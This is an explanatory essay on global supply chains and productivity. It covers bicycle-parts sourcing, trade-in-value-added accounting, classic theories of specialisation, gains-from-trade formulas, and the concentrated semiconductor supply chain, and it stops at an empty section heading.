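# Global Supply Chains, Technological Productivity and the Limits of Further Integration

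## What it means for production to be globally integrated

Most manufactured goods now contain materials, parts and services from several countries. A product's supply chain is the sequence of firms and places that turn raw materials into the finished product. Economists often use "global value chain" to mean much the same thing. *Conceptual Aspects of Global Value Chains* (Antràs, 2020) applies the term to any production process that adds value in stages, with at least two stages in different countries. These chains depend on integration, the joining of separate economies so that firms in one can buy from, sell to and specialise alongside firms in another. *Trends in Global Value Chains* (OECD, 2026) puts trade in the inputs that move along these chains at about 17% of world GDP in 2024, compared with about 31% for all trade.

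### The vocabulary, on a bicycle

The Italian firm Bianchi designs and prototypes its bicycles in Italy and assembles most of them in Taiwan and China, with parts from China, Italy, Japan, Malaysia and elsewhere. According to the Global Maritime Forum's *How important are Global Value Chains for development?*, 163 countries trade bicycle parts.

An intermediate good is a product bought to make another product. A brake is an intermediate good when Bianchi buys it to fit to a frame, and a final good when a cyclist buys it as a spare. The distinction is hard for statisticians to apply because it depends on what the buyer will do with the product, which customs forms seldom record.

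Some parts of a supply chain are sequential, as when ore is made into aluminium, then tube, then a bicycle frame. In other parts, separately made components such as frames, brakes, tyres and saddles come together at one assembly plant. Antràs calls the first shape a snake and the second a spider. In a spider, the assembler needs every component, so a plant with ten thousand frames and no brakes can't ship any bicycles, however small a part of the final price the brakes are.

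Economists care about chokepoints, which are suppliers, places or routes that handle so much of a needed input that losing them stops production elsewhere. They can be hard for shoppers to see. Cyclingnews' *Where bikes are made* describes A&J, a company with factories in Cambodia and Vietnam and capacity for more than 1.3 million frames a year. Records link it to Scott, Trek, Canyon, Bianchi, Kona and Specialized, though A&J would not confirm the list. A shopper comparing those six brands may be looking at frames from one manufacturer. A&J is probably not a chokepoint worldwide, since many other firms weld frames, but it could be one for a particular brand in a particular season.

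A sole supplier is the only firm able to provide an input at the required quality. Bicycle production has few or none. The Japanese company Shimano, for example, is a leading maker of bicycle brakes, but it has competitors. Chipmaking relies on a sole supplier, the Dutch firm ASML, for the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon.

A manufacturer that loses an input can find a substitute or draw on a buffer. Substitution means turning to another source, another material or a changed process, such as fitting a rival supplier's brakes or using steel tube instead of aluminium. This takes time, because a frame built for one type of brake may not accept another. A buffer is stock or spare capacity that keeps production going in the meantime, but it costs money. Bike Europe reports that bicycle manufacturers ordered far too much between 2020 and 2022 because they had poor information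 about their own supply chains. The excess stock drained Accell Group's finances for years and, in the magazine's account, eventually put an end to what had once been the largest bicycle factory.

### How production came apart

The standard history comes from the trade economist Richard Baldwin, whose *Global Supply Chains* (2012) describes two "unbundlings". Before steam power, moving goods was so expensive that each village made most of what it consumed. Railways and steamships lowered that cost from the 1830s, and faster from the 1870s. People could now consume goods made a continent away, and this separation of production from consumption was the first unbundling. Cross-border trade was still largely in finished goods and raw materials.

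As transport became cheaper, factories clustered instead of scattering, which Baldwin treats as a paradox that needs explaining. Cheap transport favored very large plants, which were complicated to run. The cheapest way to coordinate them was to put everyone in the same building or district, where engineers could walk over to a machine that had gone wrong. The fall in transport costs therefore exposed the cost of coordination, which steam did nothing to reduce.

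The second unbundling began in the mid-1980s, when telecommunications, computers and management software made it feasible to coordinate a complex process from a distance. Firms could move the middle stage of a three-stage factory abroad, and they had reason to because wages differed enormously between rich and poor countries. They also moved know-how. *Supply-chain trade* (Baldwin and Lopez-Gonzalez, 2013) points out that when Toyota makes parts in Thailand, it brings its own technology, management and logistics, since the parts have to fit the rest of its network exactly.

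Neither kind of trade is quite as new as this suggests. Antràs notes that Assyrian merchants were importing tin, an intermediate good, into Anatolia in the 19th century BCE. The United States and Canada signed a pact in 1965 to support a car industry that already operated across their border. Baldwin and Lopez-Gonzalez date the major change to 1985–1995, when production sharing between high-technology and low-wage countries began to grow rapidly.

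Three developments usually get the credit, and they did different jobs.

The shipping container, a standard steel box that moves from lorry to ship to train without anyone unpacking it, made transport cheaper and more predictable. Baldwin attributes the post-war fall in trade costs mainly to tariff cuts and better-organised transport, with containers as his example. But by his figures, trade costs had returned to their pre-1914 level by 1974, a decade before the second unbundling got going. Containers therefore seem to have been a precondition for it, with cheap communication the more likely trigger.

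The remaining development was political. China began admitting foreign investors after 1978 and joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell from 1989. Antràs lists the resulting jump in the share of people living under capitalism alongside information technology and the faster removal of trade barriers. These political changes greatly shifted where things are made. Baldwin and Lopez-Gonzalez calculate that China's share of world manufacturing rose by 18 percentage points between 1970 and 2010, 16 of them after 1990, while the share of the G7 group of rich economies fell from 71% to 46%. Six other countries, including Poland, gained more than half a percentage point.

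It is hard to say how much each cause contributed, because communication costs, tariffs and politics all changed within about ten years of one another. The changes also reinforced each other. Many developing countries cut their tariffs without asking for anything in return, because they wanted to attract the factories that cheap communication had made it possible to move.

Production is also somewhat less global than the term suggests. Baldwin finds that the strong links are within regions, which he calls Factory Asia, Factory North America and Factory Europe, and that these links are lopsided. American inputs made up about 37% of the value of Mexico's exports in 2007, while Mexican inputs made up about 2% of the value of America's. German inputs made up 12% of the value of Poland's exports. By the eve of the 2008 financial crisis, roughly half of world trade ran through chains that crossed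 more than one border, and that share has not grown much since.

### Counting the same value twice

Customs records alone are not enough to work out which countries depend on which. Sébastien Miroudot, an OECD analyst, gives an example with three countries in Japan Spotlight (2012). Country A makes goods worth 100 entirely from its own resources and sells them to B. B adds work worth 10 and sells the result for 110 to C, where people consume it.

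| Shipment | Recorded export | Value the exporter added | Value from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| B to C | 110 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 210 | 110 | 100 |

Customs offices record 210 of trade, although the three countries produced only 110 of value, because they count A's 100 at each of the two borders it crosses. The bilateral balances are also misleading. Of the 110 that C paid B, 100 ended up in A, but the balances show C with a deficit of 110 with B and no trade with A.

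Miroudot then supposes that A made its 100 using inputs worth 90 bought from C. Recorded trade rises to 300, but the value produced is still 110. If C puts a tariff on B to correct its "deficit", it mostly hurts its own producers, who contributed 90 of the 110.

Miroudot reports that an Apple iPod assembled in China had a factory-gate price of $144, of which less than 10% was Chinese value added and about $100 paid for components from Japan.

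To find where the value in gross exports was added, economists combine national input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from every other, into a single table for the world. They then have to trace each export back through its inputs, the inputs to those inputs, and so on. Baldwin and Lopez-Gonzalez give the example of a Mexican car that contains $3 of imported steel. One dollar of that comes from Australia, one from the United States and one from Mexico itself, because American steelmakers use Mexican inputs.

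These tables give two measures of participation. Backward participation is the foreign value added in a country's exports, meaning the imported inputs they contain, as a share of those exports. Forward participation is the value a country supplies that other countries build into their own exports, as a share of the supplying country's exports. In Miroudot's first example, B's backward participation is 100 out of 110, or about 91%. A's forward participation is 100%, because B uses everything A exports to make its own exports.

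A related measure is the share of all trade that belongs to chains crossing at least two borders. In the example, it is 200 out of 210. *Recent Developments in Global Value Chains* (Baatar, Lumba and Mariasingham, 2025) puts the actual world share at 46.3% in 2024.

A country's backward or forward participation is weak evidence of how sophisticated its industry is. Large economies score low on backward participation because they can buy so much at home. The OECD finds the United States, China and Brazil near the bottom and Luxembourg at the top. Energy exporters such as Norway and Kazakhstan score high on forward participation because other countries burn or process what they sell.

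Half of trade is a much smaller share of production, because most output never crosses a border. Baldwin and Lopez-Gonzalez found that imported inputs made up 16% of the value of world manufacturing output in 2009, and only 8% of the value of all output.

A worse problem for judging fragility is that the tables are coarse. Antràs observes that they can show where the "fabricated metal products" in American motor vehicles come from, but not the tyres, the engines or the windscreen wipers. A chokepoint is typically one firm making one component, so it can't be seen in such a broad category. The measures also weigh inputs by price, so a brake cable worth a few pence barely registers even though the bicycle cannot leave the factory without it.

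### Three separate claims

People who worry about this system tend to make three claims together. The productivity claim is that modern productivity depends on integration, so a world of smaller, separate economies would make less from the same labour and materials. The ceiling claim is that little room for further integration remains, and growth from this source is nearly over. The fragility claim is that the system breaks easily, because losing a few suppliers or routes could halt production far away.

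The ceiling claim is the most openly contested of the three. In *The peak globalisation myth*, Baldwin rejects the popular story that globalisation peaked in 2008. But all three claims need to be tested separately, because none implies another.

How much of today's output depends on integration is a separate question from how much further integration can go. Integration could be the source of much of today's output and still have a long way to go. In 2009, firms worldwide bought 91% of their service inputs and 73% of their goods inputs from suppliers in their own country, according to Baldwin and Lopez-Gonzalez. Those figures suggest plenty of room for more integration, although a good part of the 91% may be services like cleaning and building maintenance, which can't be shipped. Alternatively, every input worth trading might already be traded, with the foreign version only slightly cheaper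 than what a domestic firm could make. Integration would then have reached its limit, and undoing the trade would cost rather little.

The productivity gained from a foreign supplier is also a poor guide to the fragility it creates, because fragility depends on how long the supplier takes to replace. Suppose a bicycle assembler buys all its brake cables from one foreign plant because they are 2% cheaper there. If the plant burns down, assembly stops until another producer can set up a production line, which might take months. After that, bicycles cost only a tiny fraction more than before, so the assembler had risked a long stoppage for a very small saving. If the foreign cables were instead far better than anything available at home, but a dozen plants in different countries made them and most had spare capacity, the gain from importing them would be large and the risk of a long stoppage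 small.

The evidence so far on whether globally integrated production is fragile is mixed. Baatar and colleagues note that world exports reached an all-time high within two years of the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, even after adjusting for inflation. They also warn that specialisation has concentrated some production in a few places and left some highly specialised products with few suppliers. Both can be true because total exports can recover while some factories are still waiting for parts.

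A system can also be fragile without being close to any ceiling, or integrated at all. Baldwin's village before the railway made nearly everything it used, and when its harvest failed it had nowhere else to buy food. A railway would have made it more dependent on strangers but less likely to starve in a bad year. Whether integration adds to fragility or reduces it therefore depends on how many other suppliers exist for each input, how fast they can expand, and how long stocks last in the meantime, none of which participation rates measure.

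## How a larger market raises productivity

The claim that modern productivity depends on integration rests on an argument Adam Smith made in 1776. In the chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* titled *That the Division of Labour is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, he reasoned that people specialise only if they can sell what they make beyond their own needs. A nailmaker in the Scottish Highlands could make 1,000 nails a day, or 300,000 a year, but the farms within reach would not buy even 1,000 a year. Nobody there could live by making nails, so the local smith made them between other jobs. In his lectures, Smith estimated that a smith who was not used to making nails made three or four hundred bad ones a day, while a boy who was used to it made two thousand much better ones.

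The size of a market depends on the number of customers and the cost of reaching them. Smith calculated that a ship with six or eight men carried as much between London and Edinburgh as fifty wagons with 100 men and 400 horses. He thought this was why trades began to subdivide on coasts and navigable rivers, often long before they did inland.

### Tools that only pay in volume

Smith also believed that specialised workers invent better methods because they do the same job all day. The American economist Allyn Young thought this missed the main point. In *Increasing Returns and Economic Progress* (1928), he argued that dividing a complicated job into simple steps matters because machines can then do some of them. But a machine takes labour to make, and that labour is wasted unless the machine gets enough use. It would be foolish to make a hammer to drive one nail, or to fill a factory with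 special presses and gauges to build a hundred cars. The same is true of the equipment used to make hammers and presses.

As an invented example of how much volume can matter, suppose a new industrial machine costs $10 billion to develop and each copy then costs $150 million to build.

| Machines sold | Development cost per machine | Total cost per machine |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $20 million | $170 million |
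| 250 | $40 million | $190 million |
| 100 | $100 million | $250 million |

If customers will pay at most $200 million for the machine, it is viable in the two larger markets. In the smallest, nobody develops it, and customers keep using what they had before. A shrinking market can therefore make a product more expensive or eliminate it altogether. Splitting the market also multiplies development costs. Five closed economies that each wanted 100 machines would have to spend a total of $50 billion to develop the same machine five times.

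Young added that a market consists of buying power, which comes from what people produce. When one industry becomes more productive, it can buy more from the others, which can then afford more specialised methods of their own. He wrote that "the division of labour depends in large part upon the division of labour". Each gain leads to further gains, but slowly, because people have to learn new trades and capital takes time to accumulate. Young doubted that even an all-knowing industrial dictator could fit half a century of ordinary progress into a few years.

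He also thought that, apart from natural resources, the most important reason for American industry's high productivity was the size of the domestic market, which had no internal tariffs. That is plausible, but he offered no measurements, and the United States differed from Britain in many other ways.

### How specialist firms split off

George Stigler's *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market* (1951) explains why firms make some things for themselves even if specialists could make them more cheaply. It treats a firm as a bundle of separate activities, such as storing materials, making parts and selling the product. As volume grows, the cost per unit falls for some activities and rises for others. A firm would like to hand the first kind to a specialist who could do it for the whole industry, but a small industry doesn't have enough of that work to keep a specialist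 in business, so every firm does it at an inefficiently small scale.

Once an industry grows large enough to support a specialist, the existing firms buy the specialist's work instead of doing it themselves, and their costs fall. The specialist is at first a monopolist, but it has limited power to raise prices because its customers will go back to doing the work themselves if that costs less. As the industry grows further, more specialists enter, and some of them hand parts of their own work to other firms. Young's example was printing, where the early printers' successors include separate makers of paper, ink, type and printing machinery.

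Stigler's limit on the monopolist's price holds only while customers can still do the work themselves. After twenty years of buying a component, they may have neither the equipment nor anyone who remembers the process. If no rival specialist has appeared by then, the sole supplier will have much more power than Stigler's argument implies.

The process should also reverse when an industry shrinks. Stigler's main example is the American industry that made cotton textile machinery. It began as machine shops inside the mills, split off as the market grew, and then dropped sidelines such as locomotives and machine tools. When demand fell in the 1920s, the firms broadened their range again and took up paper machinery, oil burners and refrigerators.

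His statistical evidence is thin, as he admitted. In 1919, 13% of the American manufacturing companies in one survey used the output of one of their plants as raw material in another. In a similar survey in 1937, the figure was 10%. The share fell, as he predicted, but the change is small and the two lists of companies were constructed differently.

Later theorists have found conditions that the argument needs, so a larger market makes specialisation possible but does not guarantee it. *Market size and vertical integration* (Elberfeld, 2002) confirmed the argument in a formal model where new firms can enter freely and compete. *Entry and Vertical Disintegration* (de Fontenay and Hogendorn, 2005) showed that coordination failures can stop efficient specialists from splitting off. For example, a specialist might refuse to build a plant without committed customers, while those customers might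 refuse to close their own workshops until the plant exists.

Stigler was pessimistic about small countries that copied American industry, because American methods relied on a vast network of auxiliary firms and narrowly trained people that a small economy would lack. He thought such a country could at best follow this year's American methods, without the means to change them next year. If he was right, the main disadvantage of a small economy may be that it is less able to improve its methods, which a comparison of this year's output would largely miss.

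### When coordination is the limit

In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy (1994, first published in 1992) accepted that specialisation raises productivity but doubted that market size is what usually limits it. They noted that any large city has many paediatricians, copy editors and translators with nearly the same skills. If market size were the constraint, each of them would have narrowed their work until they had no local competitor. Paediatricians don't do this because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, and would have to take the child to several narrow specialists to find out.

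In their model, a team of *n* people divides a set of tasks equally. More people means narrower jobs and more skill at each. It also means more chances for people to shirk, to misunderstand one another, or to demand extra pay because everyone else is waiting for their part. Net output per person is

y = A·H^γ·n^θ − λ·n^β

where A is the level of technology, H is general knowledge, λ is the cost of coordination, and β is larger than θ, so that coordination costs eventually outgrow the gains. The best team size is the one at which adding another specialist brings as much extra cost as extra output:

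n* = (θ·A·H^γ / βλ)^(1/(β−θ))

Market size does not appear in this expression. It matters only if the market contains fewer than n* people.

With invented values, the model reduces to y = √n − 0.01n, where y is net output per person, n is team size and 0.01n is the output per person lost to coordination. The best team has 2,500 members and a net output of 25 per person. A market of 1,000 people would limit output to 21.6 per person, while a market of a million would do no better than one of 2,500. Halving the coordination loss to 0.005n raises the best team size to 10,000 and net output to 50 per person, provided the market is large enough to supply the team.

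Becker and Murphy attributed most of the historical growth in specialisation to greater knowledge and easier coordination. Perhaps 15% of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% of American physicians in recent decades. They conceded that their examples can be interpreted differently, since two translators who seem identical may differ in quality or serve different customers.

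Whether market size or coordination costs limit specialisation seems to depend on the product. Counting suppliers is a reasonable rough test. If dozens of firms make an equivalent component, each could have grown by absorbing the others, so something other than market size is probably preventing further specialisation. If the world market supports only one maker, as with ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines, market size looks like the constraint, and splitting the market would hurt productivity. The argument that coordination costs limit specialisation also fits Baldwin's history, in which production spread across borders in the 1980s because managing it at a distance had become cheaper.

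### A higher level or faster growth

A larger market could raise productivity once, without changing its growth rate, or it could make productivity grow faster permanently. In an economy growing at 2% a year, raising the growth rate to 2.1% matches a one-time gain of 5% after 50 years and is worth about twice as much after 100.

When a larger market makes nails cheaper, productivity reaches a higher level but does not keep growing faster. Integration has a lasting effect on growth only if it changes how fast people make discoveries. Luis Rivera-Batiz and Paul Romer worked out when this would happen in *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth* (1991). They started from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once, so joining two economies can give researchers in each the ideas of both.

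"Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth" (Rivera-Batiz and Romer, 1991) models two identical economies in which skilled people work either in research or in manufacturing. In one version, researchers draw on existing knowledge, and they produce new designs in proportion to their number multiplied by the stock of that knowledge. If the countries begin to trade goods but not ideas, inventors can sell to twice as many customers, which makes research more rewarding. But manufacturers can now use both countries' designs, which raises the value of skilled people in manufacturing just as much. Output rises to a higher level, but because nobody has a reason to switch jobs, it then grows at its old rate.

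If ideas also cross the border, each researcher can build on both countries' knowledge. Provided the two countries have been inventing different things, this doubles what a researcher can discover in a year, and growth rises permanently. In the other version of the model, research uses equipment and materials and does not draw directly on existing knowledge. Trade in goods alone then raises growth, because it enlarges the market for each invention without making research more expensive.

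*International Trade with Endogenous Technological Change*, a companion paper by Rivera-Batiz and Romer, examines why trade restrictions sometimes slow world growth and sometimes speed it up. Restrictions split up the market and cause countries to duplicate one another's research, both of which slow growth. They also change how resources are allocated, which can either slow growth or speed it up, and this effect occasionally outweighs the other two.

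Models in which integration permanently raises the growth rate fit the historical record poorly. They predict that doubling the number of researchers makes growth faster. The economist Charles Jones objected in 1995 that rich countries had greatly increased their research workforces since 1950 without growing any faster. If discoveries get harder as knowledge accumulates, a larger pool of researchers speeds up growth for a while, possibly for decades, and then leaves a permanently higher level of productivity. That is probably the safer reading of integration's effect, and it still allows for a large gain.

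### Putting a number on the gains

Trade economists have a short formula for what a country gains from trade, or equivalently what it would lose by stopping all trade:

gain = 1 − L^(1/e)

Costas Arkolakis, Arnaud Costinot and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare showed in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?* (2012) that several quite different models of trade lead to the same formula for the gains from trade, which uses two numbers, L and e. L is the share of spending that goes on home-produced goods, and e is the trade elasticity, which measures how strongly trade falls when its cost rises. A low e means foreign goods are hard to replace.

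The formula follows from one assumption about buyers, that e is the same at every level of imports. Let p be the price of home goods and P the price of the whole basket, home and foreign. The home share is then L = (P/p)^e, so P/p = L^(1/e). Without imports, the basket would contain only home goods and cost p, so the same income would buy only L^(1/e) times as much as before. The loss is therefore 1 − L^(1/e).

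| Trade elasticity | Loss if 90% of spending is on home goods | Loss if 50% is |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 13% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 65% | over 99% |

Published estimates for the United States fall towards the top of this table. About eight cents of each dollar spent there goes on imports, according to *The US Gains from Trade* (Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, 2018). The paper treats imports as purchases of the services of foreign workers and capital, and considers how much American consumers would pay to keep access to them. The estimates it reviews range from 2% to 8% of GDP, depending on assumptions about how consumers and producers behave (NBER, *How Large Are the U.S. Economy's Gains from Trade?*, 2018).

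A loss of 2% is about one ordinary year of growth, which seems small if a modern economy couldn't function without foreign suppliers. Part of the explanation is that the United States is so large that many of the gains Smith and Young described are available inside its borders. The second column of the table is a better guide for a small country.

The formula also compares two settled situations, so it leaves out stoppages like the bicycle assembler's wait for brake cables. It takes technology as given, which assumes that an isolated America would keep all its current knowledge and go on making discoveries at the same rate. Any loss of the kind that worried Stigler, or that Rivera-Batiz and Romer modelled, would be in addition to the loss the formula estimates.

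A more technical weakness is the use of one elasticity, e, for every industry. Economists usually estimate e from modest changes in trade costs, then apply it to a complete shutdown of trade. Imports that are easy to give up, such as wine and shirts, raise the average elasticity. Ralph Ossa argued in *Why Trade Matters After All* (2015) that this average hides the industries where imports are critical, and that letting e differ between industries makes the estimated gains from trade much larger.

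Suppose a country divides its spending equally between two industries and buys 90% of each industry's goods at home. One industry has an elasticity of 9 and the other an elasticity of 1. Applying the simple formula to the average elasticity of 5 gives a loss of 2%. Calculating each industry's loss separately and combining the two gives nearly 6%, almost all of it from the industry with an elasticity of 1, whose imports are hard to replace.

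Accounting for intermediate goods raises the estimated loss again, because home-produced goods contain foreign parts. If inputs make up half the cost of production, the exponent in the formula doubles, and the 2% loss becomes about 4%. Even with these corrections, the estimates don't imply that the United States is totally dependent on trade. Total dependence would require an essential input with an elasticity close to zero, meaning that no amount of money or time would produce a decent alternative. Finding out whether such inputs exist requires data on particular products, because national spending shares don't identify individual inputs.

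### What industry data show

The formula assumes a link between trade and productivity and then measures it, but researchers can also look for the link in data. *The Relationship Between Global Value Chains and Productivity*, by Criscuolo and Timmis, describes four ways it could arise. Firms can concentrate on what they do best, buy better or cheaper inputs, learn from foreign multinationals, and sell to larger markets where competition drives out the least productive firms.

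*Productivity and Innovation at the Industry Level* (Gal and Witheridge, 2019), an OECD study, covers 26 industries in 25 rich countries from 1995 to 2016, though its supply chain data end in 2014. It measures multi-factor productivity, which is the output not explained by the amounts of labour and capital used. For each industry in each country, it relates productivity growth over five years to supply chain participation at the start of that period. It removes the effects of anything that affected a whole country in a given year, such as a recession, and anything that affected an industry everywhere, such as a new technology.

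The study measures backward participation relative to an industry's own value added rather than its exports. Where backward participation was ten percentage points higher, productivity grew by about one percentage point more over the next five years. The association was stronger for manufacturers that bought from highly productive countries, and absent for those that bought from less productive ones. In services, productivity growth was associated with forward participation instead.

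Gal and Witheridge compared countries with low and typical participation in global supply chains. In manufacturing, this is roughly the difference between Norway, at 24%, and France, at almost 60%, and the higher participation is associated with 2.8% more productivity over five years. Average growth across the sample was 3.7%. They also estimated that if supply chains had kept expanding after the 2008 crisis as they had before it, productivity by 2014 would have been 0.7% higher in manufacturing and 1.1% higher in services.

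These effects are sizeable if integration caused them, but the study provides only weak evidence that it did. Measuring participation first and growth afterwards makes it less likely that growth caused participation, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. A well-run industry that is about to modernise might import more components and also become more productive, even though it would have improved with domestic components too. When Gal and Witheridge compared each industry only with its own past, which removes permanent differences such as good management, the estimate fell by about a fifth and became much less certain. When they allowed for the tendency of low-productivity industries to catch up, it fell by nearly two-thirds. They suggest that future work look at major trade liberalisations, where the change in participation comes from outside the industry.

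Five-year windows can't distinguish a lasting increase in growth from a one-time rise in the level of productivity either, since an industry halfway through a one-time improvement looks the same as one that will grow faster forever. The longer record gives some reason to doubt that the increase in growth is lasting. Criscuolo and Timmis note that the productivity slowdown in rich countries appears to have begun before the 2008 crisis, while supply chains were still expanding rapidly.

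## How a chip is made across many countries

Following a single product helps identify inputs that are close to irreplaceable. Few products pass through as many specialised firms as an advanced computer chip, a piece of silicon that can carry tens of billions of transistors (tiny electrical switches). World chip sales reached a record $795.6 billion in 2025 (LaRocca, 2026, *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*).

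The American company Nvidia, for example, designs and sells processors for data centres. A Taiwanese company prints the design onto silicon, and South Korean or American companies make the memory that sits beside the processor. Another factory joins the pieces, seals them in a package and tests the result.

### From design software to bare silicon

Engineers write a description of the circuit, and electronic design automation software turns it into a layout and checks it for errors. Three suppliers held about 70% of the market for this software in 2022, according to *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026). The three, Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor Graphics, are based in the United States, although the German firm Siemens owns Mentor. Designers also license ready-made circuit blocks from firms such as Arm, a British company with a Japanese majority owner.

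American companies had about 69% of the chip design market in 2024, Taiwanese companies 17% and Chinese companies 12%. In 2025, Nvidia took 57% of the revenue of the ten largest design firms. The national shares are based on where companies have their headquarters, and their engineers may work in other countries. *Complexities and Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Hillrichs and Wölfl, 2025) leaves design out of its trade analysis because data on trade in services are too coarse.

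The silicon starts as quartz, which chemical firms turn into polysilicon with only a few foreign atoms per hundred billion. Wacker in Germany, Hemlock in the United States and Tokuyama in Japan are the main producers of polysilicon this pure. Wafer makers melt the polysilicon, pull a single crystal from it and slice the crystal into discs about 30 centimetres across. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, make roughly half of the world's wafers, and firms in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea make most of the rest.

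The fab, the factory that prints the chips, also needs masks and photoresist. A mask is a plate carrying the pattern for one layer of the chip, and an advanced chip needs dozens. Photoresist is a coating that changes chemically where light hits it. Japanese companies make most of the advanced photoresist and nearly all of the blank plates for masks with the finest patterns. In 2025, chipmakers spent $45.8 billion on fabrication materials and $27.4 billion on packaging materials, according to the trade association SEMI (2026).

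Two materials that meet the same specification may not be interchangeable, because trace impurities can ruin a chip and engineers tune each process to one supplier's product. A chipmaker therefore has to qualify a new supplier by running trial wafers and checking the finished chips for defects and early failure. Companies seldom publish how long this takes. As a rough guide, a new source of a familiar gas may need a few months, and a new photoresist or wafer supplier about a year. Moving a finished design to another company's fab can take one to two years, because engineers have to redo much of the layout.

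Losing some inputs would also hurt sooner than losing others. A designer cut off from design software could keep selling existing chips for years, while a fab cut off from photoresist would stop as soon as its stock ran out.

### Printing, stacking and packaging

A fab builds the chip in layers. For each one, machines deposit a thin film on the wafer, coat it with photoresist, shine light through a mask and etch away the parts of the film that the resist no longer protects. Other steps implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, and the last layers are copper wiring. The whole process has hundreds of steps and takes around three months for an advanced chip. The air in the fab must have a thousand times fewer particles than the air in a hospital operating theatre, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026). The finest layers need ASML's lithography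 machines.

Nvidia's main manufacturer is TSMC, the largest foundry, which is a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Tung, who is Taiwan's representative in Singapore, gives these shares of world foundry revenue from the research firm TrendForce:

| Foundry | Home | Early 2023 | Early 2024 | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan | 60.1% | 61.7% | 67.6% | 72.3% |
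| Samsung | South Korea | 12.4% | 11.0% | 7.7% | 6.5% |
| SMIC | China | 5.3% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 5.1% |
| UMC | Taiwan | 6.4% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| GlobalFoundries | United States | 6.6% | 5.1% | 4.2% | 3.3% |

TSMC's 72% is a share of foundry revenue, which overstates its share of all the chips made. The table leaves out companies that make their own designs, which accounted for about 70% of chip sales in 2019, according to *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* (Haramboure, Lalanne and colleagues, 2023). TSMC also charges far more for an advanced wafer than its rivals do for an ordinary one. But the 72% understates TSMC's position in the most advanced chips, where the Stanford Emerging Technology Review puts its share of manufacturing at 90% in 2024.

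The processor needs fast access to data, but the memory that stores it requires a different manufacturing process, so the two can't share a piece of silicon. Memory makers stack several chips and run wires vertically through the stack to make high-bandwidth memory. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply nearly all of it. Even a leading firm can struggle to qualify as a supplier. Samsung had made memory chips for decades, but it reportedly spent about 18 months getting one generation of this memory through Nvidia's tests.

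A packaging plant then mounts the processor and memory side by side on an interposer, a base layer with very fine wiring. TSMC's version of this process has been in short supply since 2023. TrendForce expects the shortage to ease slightly by 2027, as TSMC expands its capacity by more than 60% and excess orders go to other firms, such as Taiwan's SPIL and the American firm Amkor. According to Tung, Nvidia reserved packaging capacity and materials early, while Google was slower to secure critical components and could not expand its products as fast as it wanted.

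Yet this stage adds less value than most. Haramboure and colleagues estimate that assembly, testing and packaging account for only about 5% of the chip industry's value.

### Why the stages separated

One reason is that the stages need very different amounts of capital. In the breakdown that Haramboure and colleagues use, design accounts for about half of the industry's value and 10–15% of its spending on plant and equipment, while fabrication accounts for about a quarter of the value and almost two-thirds of the spending. Fabrication therefore needs roughly ten times as much physical investment per dollar of value as design does.

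Haramboure and colleagues put the cost of a leading-edge fab at $10–20 billion. A $15 billion fab that lost its value evenly over five years would depreciate by $3 billion a year, whether or not the machines were running. If it processed 600,000 wafers a year, the depreciation would come to $5,000 per wafer. At half that volume, it would be $10,000. A company that sells only its own chips would struggle to keep such a factory full in both good years and bad, but a foundry can pool the orders of hundreds of customers.

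TSMC, founded in 1987 with nearly half its capital from Taiwan's government, was the first company to make only chips designed by other firms. It resembles the specialist in Stigler's theory. Foundries also made it much cheaper to start a design company, because "fabless" firms, which design chips without making them, could sell a product without building a factory. Hillrichs and Wölfl add that this arrangement required legal protection for designs, since a designer has to hand its most valuable asset to a manufacturer that also works for its competitors.

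The American Economic Liberties Project (2024), which campaigns against monopolies, puts more weight on finance. It attributes the American move to fabless production to investors' pressure on companies to avoid large capital spending, and to decades of policy that allowed it. The two explanations are compatible, since the high cost of fabs was the spending investors wanted to avoid. Finance also helps explain why so much of the manufacturing left the United States, since an American foundry could have pooled orders just as well. The US share of world fabrication capacity fell from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2021, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review.

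Packaging moved abroad first because it needed many workers with relatively little training. The American firm Fairchild was assembling chips in Hong Kong in the early 1960s, two decades before Baldwin's second unbundling. Chips are so light and valuable that air freight barely affects their price, and wiring them into packages by hand needed less long-distance coordination than making car parts.

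### The shrinking leading edge

The number of companies able to make the most advanced processors has fallen with almost every generation. The industry names each generation by a length in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. This length once measured a real feature of the chip, but the Stanford Emerging Technology Review notes that it is now a marketing label. Published counts of manufacturers differ, mainly because only some include firms that adopted a generation years late, so the figures below for earlier generations are approximate.

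| Generation | Volume production from about | Companies at the front |
|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2001 | 25 |
| 90 nm | 2004 | 18 |
| 65 nm | 2006 | 14 |
| 32/28 nm | 2010–11 | 10 |
| 16/14 nm | 2014–15 | 5 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 3 |
| 3 nm | 2022 | 2 |

GlobalFoundries stopped pursuing the most advanced chips in 2018, when it abandoned its 7 nm process. By April 2024, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still mass-produced advanced logic chips, and Intel made none at 3 nm, according to American Affairs' *How Intel's Innovation Problem Became a National Security Crisis*. The number of leading manufacturers may have stopped falling since then. Intel began volume production on a newer process in Arizona in late 2025, which probably brings the number at the leading edge back to three, and China's SMIC has made chips of roughly the 7 nm generation.

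This is the reverse of Stigler's prediction that more specialists would enter as an industry grew. The chip market grew enormously, but so did the cost of a fab and of the research for each new process. The first company to get a process working also wins the most profitable orders, which pay for developing the next process. In the first quarter of 2026, TSMC's revenue rose by about $2.1 billion from the previous quarter, while the combined revenue of the ten largest foundries, including TSMC, rose by only $1.7 billion.

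### Five billion dollars of gas

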